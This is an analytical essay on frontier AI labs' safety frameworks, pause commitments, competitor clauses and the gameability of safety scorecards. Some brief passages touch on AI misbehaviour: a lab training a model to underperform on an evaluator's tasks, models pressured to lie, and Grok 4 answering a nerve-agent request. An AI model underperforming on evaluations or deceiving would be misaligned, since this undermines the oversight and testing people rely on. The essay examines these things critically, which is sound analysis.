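In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. A footnote also let them make the final decision wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous. They still decide most questions. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other labs' models create the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults, must now approve too. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which was a real improvement because the request no longer has to come from management.

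Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause since 2023. That year it promised to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models got ahead of its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Its 2025 policy allowed it to use temporary safeguards instead if they gave the same assurance, and it expected to need stronger restrictions only rarely. Since February 2026 it has committed to delay a model that can automate AI research only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all the competitors who have one, or soon will, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk.

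Neither condition covers the situation that worries people most, in which several labs are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but has not committed to doing so.

#### Competitors and amendments

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if other labs' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its escape clause covered only extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments before using it. By 2025 Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. As Williams and Freund put it, the old policy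 started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if competitors were careless, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors are careful or Anthropic is well ahead.

Anthropic changed the policy instead of using the escape clause, so it didn't have to show that any competitor had crossed a threshold. Amending the policy was the easiest way out. The board had to approve the change and the company had to publish it, but the rule required no notice period or consent from anyone outside the company.

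The timing of some amendments looks suspicious. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped this promise in March 2025, less than two months before it first turned on ASL-3. On May 14, eight days before turning on ASL-3, it excluded certain employees with privileged access from the list of people the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. It may have loosened its rules because it would soon have to meet them. But a lab may also study its rules most closely when it is about to apply them, so sincere corrections would tend to come at the same time.

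One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the late changes ever make the rules stricter. Some of Anthropic's did, including the trust's new powers and a requirement to disclose when it has removed something from a public report. These changes improved oversight, but the changes to the conditions that would make Anthropic stop mostly loosened them.

### Anthropic's reasons

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave for version 3.0 was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, partly because newer models were available by the time such studies finished.

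Another problem was that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The think tank RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time its models became this dangerous, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, but a lab intent on gaming the test might well have done so.

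The main argument was that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this, but they point out that a company with this view should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic seemed to be.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, as Karnofsky's remark about "pressure" suggested. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is over the threshold, in which case releasing it would do 10 units of harm. The expected harm of release is 3 units. If declaring the threshold crossed would do the lab 1 unit of harm because the safeguards are ready, the lab will declare it. If it would do 8 units of harm because all work has to stop for a year, the lab will look for reasons to think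 that the model falls short. The evidence about the model is the same in both cases, so a severe consequence can bias the assessment when the lab does it itself.

Anthropic responded to this problem by softening the consequence. It could instead have kept the consequence and let somebody else decide. Anthropic argues, fairly, that no well-established organisations exist to review such reports. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with such organisations would help to create them.

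#### Did the old policy ever bind anyone?

Critics of the change say that a commitment its maker can rewrite is no commitment. If they are right, whether Anthropic would pause always depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they didn't. If the promise had depended on competitors from the start, Anthropic could have written that in the policy.

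Karnofsky replies by pointing to the escape clauses in his earlier writing, and he adds that nobody should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change only in its details. But the early proposals he worked on required a developer that used an escape clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

The text of the 2023 policy partly supports each side. Anthropic announced that it would revise the policy, and warned that its guesses about the highest safety levels would probably look little like the final version. But it also wrote that it expected "most updates to this process to be incremental", and gave adding a new safety level as an example. Readers who took this at face value had no reason to expect Anthropic to remove the promise to pause, whatever its employees told them in private.

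Critics would be wrong to say that the policy had no effect. Karnofsky thinks that Anthropic's defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons are stronger than they would have been without it, and the events of May 2025 make this plausible. The policy influenced Anthropic as long as following it was less burdensome than changing it. That stopped being true when Anthropic's leaders came to expect that the next thresholds might require a pause of years. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest amendment to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. Their view is reasonable, but it implies that outsiders who treated the promise as evidence of sincerity gave it too much weight.

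### Clauses about competitors

Other labs had competitor clauses before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. The clause in the *Preparedness Framework* itself is more careful than that summary. It requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

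This is one of the better escape clauses, because OpenAI can use it only after another lab has acted and can't use it in secret. Two labs with such clauses could not lead each other to abandon their safeguards entirely, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third lab with almost no safeguards could lead both to weaken theirs. If it blocked 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocked 99%, OpenAI could in principle fall to 11% and still be more protective. The requirement not to increase the overall risk might not prevent this, because the third lab would already have made the danger available to everyone. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the clause's conditions.

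Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is looser, saying that the lab's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It doesn't specify how many organisations, how similar their protocols must be, or whether the lab would announce that it had stopped following its own. A sincere lab could write this because it believes that safeguards at one company do little good, but almost anything the lab did would be compatible with this condition.

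Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) makes its condition for stopping depend on competitors' models. A model reaches the most serious level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, which it wouldn't if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible. This may be reasonable, since withholding the second such model might protect nobody. But the second lab to build a dangerous model would never have to stop, and if two labs released theirs in the same week, each could cite the other's model as the reason its own didn't qualify. A tracker that checked only for a section on competitors could easily miss this.

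### A trigger that OpenAI reached

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required extra safeguards for Critical models even during development, but left most of the details for later. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that this "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

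In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. This came shortly after a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused certain advanced training and began to rewrite the framework, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was Critical and would need stronger safeguards.

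OpenAI deserves credit for declaring the threshold crossed when it could have argued that the evidence was still preliminary. The UK AI Security Institute later ran its own tests and found that they supported the rating. But because OpenAI had left the consequence largely unspecified, it could decide what a Critical model required when it already had one and knew what it would give up under each option. The rewrite may have produced better safeguards than a guess made in 2025 would have. But outsiders could learn little from it about whether OpenAI keeps its word, because OpenAI had committed to so little in advance.

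### The pause statements of 2026

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for some kind of conditional pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that their statements were vague, and this is true of nearly all of the seven parts. The statements have no defined trigger, no judge and no deadline, and they call for verification without specifying what to verify. The consequence could be anything from a slightly slower schedule to a complete stop. The requirement that other companies join works as an escape clause, because if one large developer refuses, all the others are released. An amendment rule would be pointless because the terms are not definite enough to amend.

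A promise to pause only if other developers do also has a low expected cost. If a pause needs four other developers and each is independently 50% likely to join, all four will join about 6% of the time. A lab that would lose $10 billion by pausing therefore expects its promise to cost about $600 million, and even less if it doubts that anyone could verify the pause. If every lab makes this promise, they can all continue indefinitely without breaking it.

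The labs may still be sincere. A lab that badly wants a pause but thinks stopping alone would be useless has to make its offer conditional. It can still make the offer specific, for example by naming the companies that would have to sign, the inspectors it would admit and the date it would stop if the others had signed. It could also pay for the inspection methods without waiting for anyone else. These steps give outsiders more evidence of its sincerity than repeated statements of support.

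### A waiting period and two dates

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed something more definite, a law under which a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

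The proposal specifies a 60-day wait, so outsiders could notice if a lab waited only 20. It also gives the job of judging to someone outside the company. The trigger is less clear, since labs will disagree about whether a model is "much stronger" than the last one. The effect of the wait also depends heavily on when it begins. If a lab normally spends 70 days testing and preparing a model before relying on it for research, a 60-day wait that begins when training ends won't delay that research at all. The delay could be serious if the wait begins only when the lab first puts the model to work internally.

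Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules that favour it. A kinder explanation is that Amodei wants a law because a wait that applied only to Anthropic would let its competitors catch up. His proposal doesn't commit Anthropic to anything until Congress acts, but the company could provide some evidence of its sincerity now by publishing how long it waits with each of its models.

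The White House announced commitments with firmer dates on December 3, 2026. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

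These commitments don't depend on dangerous capabilities or on what competitors do, so there is no threshold to argue about. In January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But the companies have promised much less than a pause. They could hire an auditor and show it little, and the auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls that they will presumably examine. Labs accept precise promises more easily when they are small, so a tracker that rewarded only precision would favour small promises.

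### Making a condition testable

A large promise can also be precise. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead is a useful example to rewrite, because it is the closest remaining commitment to the old promise to pause. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Part | Anthropic's version | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Its model completes at least 100 of 200 secret research tasks that would each take a skilled engineer a week, and no competitor's released model completes more than 50 |
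| Measurement | Its own analysis | A named outside evaluator runs the tasks, using the lab's best tools and a version of the model without safeguards |
| Judge | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The evaluator, whose result the lab may dispute in public but not overrule |
| Deadline | None | A result within 30 days of the end of training, and action within another 7 |
| Consequence | Delay "as needed" until there is a strong argument that it has contained the risk | No release, and no use in building other models, until the evaluator confirms that a published list of safeguards is in place |
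| Escape clause | It no longer believes that it has a significant lead | A competitor's released model completes 100 tasks, and the lab announces which safeguards are still missing |
| Amendment rule | The board can change the policy at any time | Changes take effect after six months and never apply to a model already in training |

A determined lab could still game this version. It might train a model to be slightly worse at the kind of task it expects the evaluator to set. It could also stop at 99 tasks, although a model that completes 99 is about as dangerous as one that completes 100. But it would have to do these things deliberately, and some of its employees would know. With the original wording, the lab's leaders could persuade themselves that a competitor was close behind.

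Even a sincere lab may have reasons to avoid such precise conditions. Nobody in 2023 knew which capabilities would matter in 2026. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this level of ability didn't justify those safeguards, and a rigid rule would have made it spend money and staff on the wrong danger. Karnofsky argues that a mistaken commitment can also discredit safety measures inside a company if it causes a lot of trouble for little benefit. If a lab publishes an exact test, its engineers may improve the model's score without making the model any safer.

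Legal rules can also be precise, like a speed limit, or vague, like a duty to drive with reasonable care. Both kinds can work, but the vague duty works because a court applies it after an accident. It would be much less useful if drivers judged their own care and could change the duty afterward.

Uncertainty about AI is therefore a good reason for a vague trigger, and sometimes for a vague measurement, but a much weaker reason for vagueness in the other parts of a condition. A lab doesn't need to predict the abilities of future models to name an outside judge, set a date for the decision, or promise six months' notice before it changes the rules. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could have unconditionally promised a minimum level of safety staffing, or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. A lab that is vague only about the technology may simply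 be admitting what it doesn't know, but if it is just as vague about who decides and when, outsiders should give its condition little weight as evidence of sincerity.

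## How scorecards can be satisfied without a change in conduct

Few outsiders will read nine versions of Anthropic's policy to find out what it still promises. Most rely on trackers, which turn the labs' promises and conduct into scores simple enough for a headline. A lab can raise its score by behaving better, but there are often easier ways to raise it.

### How a tracker arrives at a score

Suppose a tracker wants to know whether employees can safely report that their lab is breaking its own rules. The tracker can't observe this directly, so it chooses an indicator, such as whether the lab has a whistleblowing policy. It then collects evidence, mostly from the lab's own website, and compares it with a rubric that sets out what earns a point. It also decides how much the point counts toward the overall score.

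A lab can raise its score without making its employees any safer. It can publish a policy with the right wording and let managers ignore it. It can leave the number of complaints that led to no action out of its reports. If the rubric gives the point for any written ban on retaliation, the lab earns no more by also paying for an independent investigator. If the weights are public, the lab can look for the cheapest points. If an outside hotline costs $1 million a year, a web page about speaking up costs $5,000, and each is worth one point, a lab that cares only about its score will choose the web page.

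An indicator can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so only after journalists revealed that the policy contained very restrictive clauses against criticising the company. A tracker that used only this indicator would have ranked OpenAI first for whistleblowing as a result of that scandal.

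### Sixteen promises in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral in France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China.

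*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains fairly specific promises. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

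The companies received much of the credit on the day they signed. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the agreement a "world first", and the government's announcement included approving comments from executives at most of the companies. The work wasn't due for nearly nine months, and the agreement set no penalty for failing to do it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the promises but expressed concern that people noticed only whether a company had a safety plan, and rarely checked what the plan said or whether the company followed it.

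#### What the tracker found

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the promise. Six received an F. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies.

By December 2025, four more companies had signed and twelve of the twenty had published policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that ten of the original sixteen had published a framework. Of the other six, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had not published one, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and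 Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

xAI (2025) published a document on the day of the deadline, with "DRAFT" printed across every page.

| What the companies promised in Seoul | What xAI's draft offered |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for intolerable risk that somebody could check | "X%" on each test, followed by an example figure |
| Coverage of their frontier models | Only "future models not currently in development" |
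| A process for models that exceed a threshold | A release might still go ahead if the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks |
| No development or deployment if they can't keep the risk tolerable | An intention to build in adequate safeguards before general release |

xAI's draft policy would have looked respectable to anyone who skimmed it, because it named real tests and gave reference scores for them. On a test of practical virology, the example threshold was 15%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best AI model scored 35.4%. But xAI left the actual thresholds for a later version. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the policy would apply to xAI's next models, because they didn't know which models the company was already developing.

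Google and Meta published longer documents in the week before the deadline. Google's, an update of an earlier framework, said that the lab's adoption of its protocols might depend on what other companies did. Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from theft, but only as far as this was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, and withhold sensitive information. It has no exception for companies whose competitors are careless, or for safeguards that would be bad for business.

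#### Do these documents count?

Scorecards can be satisfied by publication, which was only part of what the labs promised. xAI met the deadline for producing a document but missed the one for setting thresholds. Google and Meta published frameworks but weakened the commitment not to deploy dangerous models. A tracker that records only a yes or no for each company will be wrong about all three, because each kept some of the promise and broke the rest.

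A single checkbox also rewards timing over content. If the point is for publishing by February 10, a company scores better by publishing a document with the placeholder "X%" on that date than by publishing one with real numbers on March 10. It can add any number of disclaimers without losing the point.

All three can be read charitably. A company that publishes its conditions is more open than one that privately intends to ignore its promise when a competitor gets ahead. xAI was also a young company with few safety staff, and it presented its draft as unfinished and promised a new version within three months.

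xAI then missed that deadline too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported in May. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The final framework came out in August. The tracker AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI had dropped most of the draft's test thresholds, and that Grok 4's results on hacking tests were well above the draft's example figures. xAI may have dropped them because the tests could no longer show that a model was safe. It may also have noticed that its own model would fail.

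The new framework did set some numerical limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie and answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions. AI Lab Watch thinks the first limit is far too loose and the test measures the wrong thing. xAI reported that Grok 4 easily met the second limit, answering at most 1% of harmful questions on xAI's own test. But a week after xAI published that figure, the model still answered a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent. AI Lab Watch suspects that xAI's test questions were unrealistic.

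Publishing a framework didn't guarantee good conduct at Google either. About two months after the deadline, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google called the release experimental and published a report later that month. A tracker that checked only for a framework would have recorded neither the missing report nor its later publication.

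### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier set of promises in much more detail. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments cover testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and five other subjects.

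The commitments were worded too loosely to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the sixteen companies, they searched for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and discussed the others with the rest of the team. This is decent agreement, but two careful readers still disagreed about a quarter of the answers, so a company has some room to write documents that scorers could read more generously.

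The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but this can't be right. It would take 11 of the 48 available points, and the five companies that scored above zero earned at most two each.)

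Some points were easy to earn. All sixteen companies got one for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined a government consortium. They all got another for reporting what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that contradicted it. This rule was consistent, and perhaps the only fair way to interpret such a vague commitment, but a company could exploit it by taking one small step on every subject.

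The companies scored highest on watermarking, with an average of 92%. Watermarking means marking audio and images so that people can tell an AI made them. But half the companies didn't make audio or image models, so they got all four points without doing anything. Those four points were 13% of the 30 available, which was Apple's entire score.

Each indicator counts equally, so a commitment counts for more if the researchers split it into more indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three. A company that left its model weights completely unprotected could still score 90%.

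#### Openness and conduct in one number

Wang, Huang and colleagues used only what the companies had published. This is fair to the companies, since each controls its own score and none loses points because of a rumour. But a company earns a point only if it both does something and documents it.

Suppose Lab A does 90% of what it promised and documents half of that, while Lab B does half of what it promised and documents 90% of that. A scorecard that counts only documented work gives both 45%. If Lab A then hires somebody to write everything up, its score doubles to 90%, though its conduct hasn't changed. Lab A could even cut its safety work by a third and document all of the rest, and a tracker would report the rise from 45% to 60% as progress.

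The 17% for weight security is therefore hard to interpret. Some companies probably protect their models badly, but others may be keeping quiet to avoid helping thieves. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that each of the three points was earned by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

Even a perfect record of conduct wouldn't show that the promise had changed anything. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted. Checking this would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed, which the researchers recommend that companies report.

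### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to assess conduct more broadly in its Summer 2026 index by using news reports, outside tests and a company survey as well as the labs' own documents. The index covers nine companies with 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results.

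Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Reusing the indicators lets outsiders compare one year with the next, but it also tells the labs in advance most of what they will be graded on. The lack of fixed weights limits this problem, because a lab can't calculate exactly how much a new document will raise its grade. It also makes the grades harder to interpret. Suppose a lab deserves an A (4.0) for its written policies and an F (0) for how it treats employees who complain. A reviewer who gives the policies three quarters of the weight will award a B (3.0), and one who gives them a quarter will award a D (1.0). Their grades average to a C (2.0), and readers can't see why because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

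The three leading labs all received their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This pattern would be likely if labs went after the easiest points first, but sincere labs could show it too, because publishing a document is easier than solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

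#### The survey

The institute sent the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record, and it counts answering as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, answering would be worth up to a sixtieth of the overall grade, or about 0.07 points. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Most of the gaps in score are far too large for this indicator to explain, but Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

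A company's survey answers can matter more than whether it answered, because they also serve as evidence for other indicators. For instance, the reviewers' grading sheet describes Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own survey response. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

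Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, was pleased that more than half the companies took part, when at first few had been interested. "It shows that they care," he said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They may care about safety, or only about their grade or how it would look to refuse. An insincere lab could easily take part, since answering takes a few employees some days and companies can skip any question they find difficult or inconvenient.

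A company's admissions in the survey are better evidence. OpenAI wrote that many of its own teams were already using the model before outside testers finished their work, and that it had no written requirement to report serious incidents to any outside body. It could have skipped both questions, and it must have expected critics to quote its answers, since the institute publishes them.

#### Safeguards

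The institute has made its index harder to satisfy just by writing good policies. It scores the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its record of treating whistleblowers, and reviewers marked several companies down because the two didn't match. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, are based partly on what companies have done, so a well-written policy alone can't earn full credit.

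It also added questions about whether outside evaluators depend on the company they are testing. A company can easily earn a point for using external testers if those testers need its money. OpenAI listed six organisations as having no governance ties to it, but only three of them as having no financial ties. Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers and that the payment never depends on their conclusions. Paying testers is normal, but readers of earlier editions might have assumed that the testers were more independent.

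The reviewers then criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the payments, and other companies for disclosing too little about their testers. Both criticisms are reasonable, but a lab deciding how to fill in next year's survey may notice that companies were criticised whether or not they were candid.

A low grade doesn't always mean poor conduct. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add safeguards. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The head of Z.ai signed it, although his company still hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

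### What labs choose to reveal

*Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models which metrics an agent would want its evaluator to know about. The evaluator pays the agent to do a task without knowing how much the task will cost the agent. The agent knows of a metric related to this cost, but the evaluator doesn't know the metric exists unless the agent reveals it.

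For example, suppose a government pays a lab to carry out safety studies, each worth 11 to the government. Each study is equally likely to be one of four kinds, which cost the lab 2, 4, 8 and 9. The lab accepts any price that covers its cost. If the government can't tell the kinds apart, its best price is 4, and the lab does only the two cheapest kinds.

| What the government learns | Prices it offers | Studies the lab accepts | Lab's average gain | Government's average gain |
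|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 for all | The two cheapest | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Which studies are the two hardest | 9 for those, 4 for the rest | All four | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Which study is the easiest | 2 for that one, 4 for the rest | The two cheapest | 0 | 4 |

The government gains from learning which studies are hard and from learning which one is easy. The lab gains from revealing the hard ones, because the government then pays enough to make them worthwhile, but it loses from revealing the easy one, because the government stops overpaying for it. Wang, Jordan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their example, a university tells a government funder how many low-income students it teaches but not how much it expects from private donors.

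Trackers reward labs with credit instead of money, but labs have a similar incentive. A lab will gladly report how much computing power it used on safety tests, but it has less reason to mention that a safeguard took one engineer an afternoon. Outsiders will then overestimate the lab's effort, even if every number it publishes is accurate.

Labs also have more freedom than the agent in the model, who can't lie about the metric and has to decide whether to reveal it before knowing the result. A lab can look at its results first. If its AI model passes six of ten safety tests and the lab publishes only those six, readers see a perfect record. A tracker who knows there were ten tests can count the missing four as failures, much as Wang, Huang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no evidence. But a tracker can't do this for tests they don't know about.

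Outside testing only partly solves the problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has to approve anything testers publish about their work before a model's release, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of what testers find. Both companies may have good reasons, such as keeping dangerous details secret. METR did publish its own account of testing an OpenAI model, and noted that OpenAI's review hadn't changed METR's conclusions.

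Vague disclosure isn't necessarily a bad sign. Wang, Jordan and colleagues find that an agent may prefer to reveal a metric with random noise added, and that both sides can be better off than if the agent had hidden it. A lab that won't publish its exact security arrangements might similarly agree to publish a rough rating. But the noise in their model is random, whereas a lab can choose to be precise where it does well and vague where it does badly.

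### Telling gaming from ordinary compliance

A lab is complying if it publishes a framework because it promised to and then follows it, even if it does so without enthusiasm and finishes the document the night before the deadline. A good score or a last-minute document is therefore weak evidence of gaming.

Related conduct that earns no points is more informative. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or gaming, and 70% of each kind improve their whistleblowing policy once a tracker scores it. Seeing the improvement leaves the outsider's confidence that the lab is sincere at 50%. Suppose also that 50% of sincere labs but only 10% of gaming labs start investigating complaints faster, which nobody scores. Seeing that a lab has done this raises the outsider's confidence to 83%, and seeing that it hasn't lowers it to 36%.

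Outsiders can also look at what a lab does the first time its policy becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's framework led it to turn on stricter safeguards in May 2025. After xAI published its draft policy, its next major release came out without a safety report.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence of whether a lab meant to follow its framework. If the lab wrote it for show, staff might discuss the tracker's rubric at length in emails and never mention who will run the tests. A budget and a named employee would suggest that the lab meant to follow it. Outsiders rarely see such records, but they can ask for some of the same facts, such as when the lab last used the framework to make a decision and what it would have done otherwise.

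By these standards, xAI's draft looks more like neglect than a careful attempt to deceive, because a company trying hard to game the Seoul commitments would have replaced the placeholder "X%" with a number.

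## How evaluators can keep their tests informative

Outsiders rarely see a lab's budgets or emails, but they decide how much credit to give each sign of sincerity, how much to reveal about their criteria, and which claims to check. These choices affect how much a lab can gain by gaming a test. Each remedy has drawbacks, and some remedies conflict with each other.

### Giving gameable signs less weight

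If a tracker gives sacrifices less weight because labs exaggerate them, labs gain less by exaggerating and so do less of it. In the earlier example, Lab A would give up more in private, but Lab B is better at gaming. If the manipulation factor m is 4, a tracker that gives sacrifices a weight of 0.6 wrongly ranks Lab B first, while one that uses 0.4 correctly ranks Lab A first.

Frankel and Kartik calculate the best weight for a simple case in which m is 1 and conviction and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. The weights below come from their example, and the other figures follow from their formulas. The error is the average squared gap between the tracker's estimate and the lab's real conviction, scaled so that guessing the average for every lab scores 1.

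| Tracker's policy | Weight | Variation that reflects conviction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore sacrifices | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Take them at face value | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Keep adjusting until the weight fits the evidence | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Commit to a lower weight | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

A tracker that ignores sacrifices gives labs no reason to exaggerate them, but it doesn't use the honest data it gets. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data, so lowering it slightly reduces accuracy very little. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which improves the data enough to more than make up for that loss.

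The drawback is that the tracker has to keep using a weight that looks too low. Once labs respond to a weight of 0.59, their sacrifices are good enough evidence to justify a weight of 0.74, so the tracker will want to raise the weight. If labs expect it to do so, they will keep exaggerating. A tracker can make its commitment more believable by publishing the weight along with a date before which it won't change.

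The extra discount should also be modest. When conviction and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is at most about 21% below the weight that fits the evidence. If a gesture still completely separates sincere labs from insincere ones, a tracker gains nothing by underweighting it.

A bigger difficulty is that labs perform for many audiences. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that is alone in underusing credit data is at a disadvantage to its competitors. A newspaper that plays down a lab's dramatic gesture may likewise lose readers to one that doesn't, and the lab will still get most of its publicity. Underweighting therefore works best for an influential evaluator, such as a regulator or a large investor.

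### Hiding the criteria

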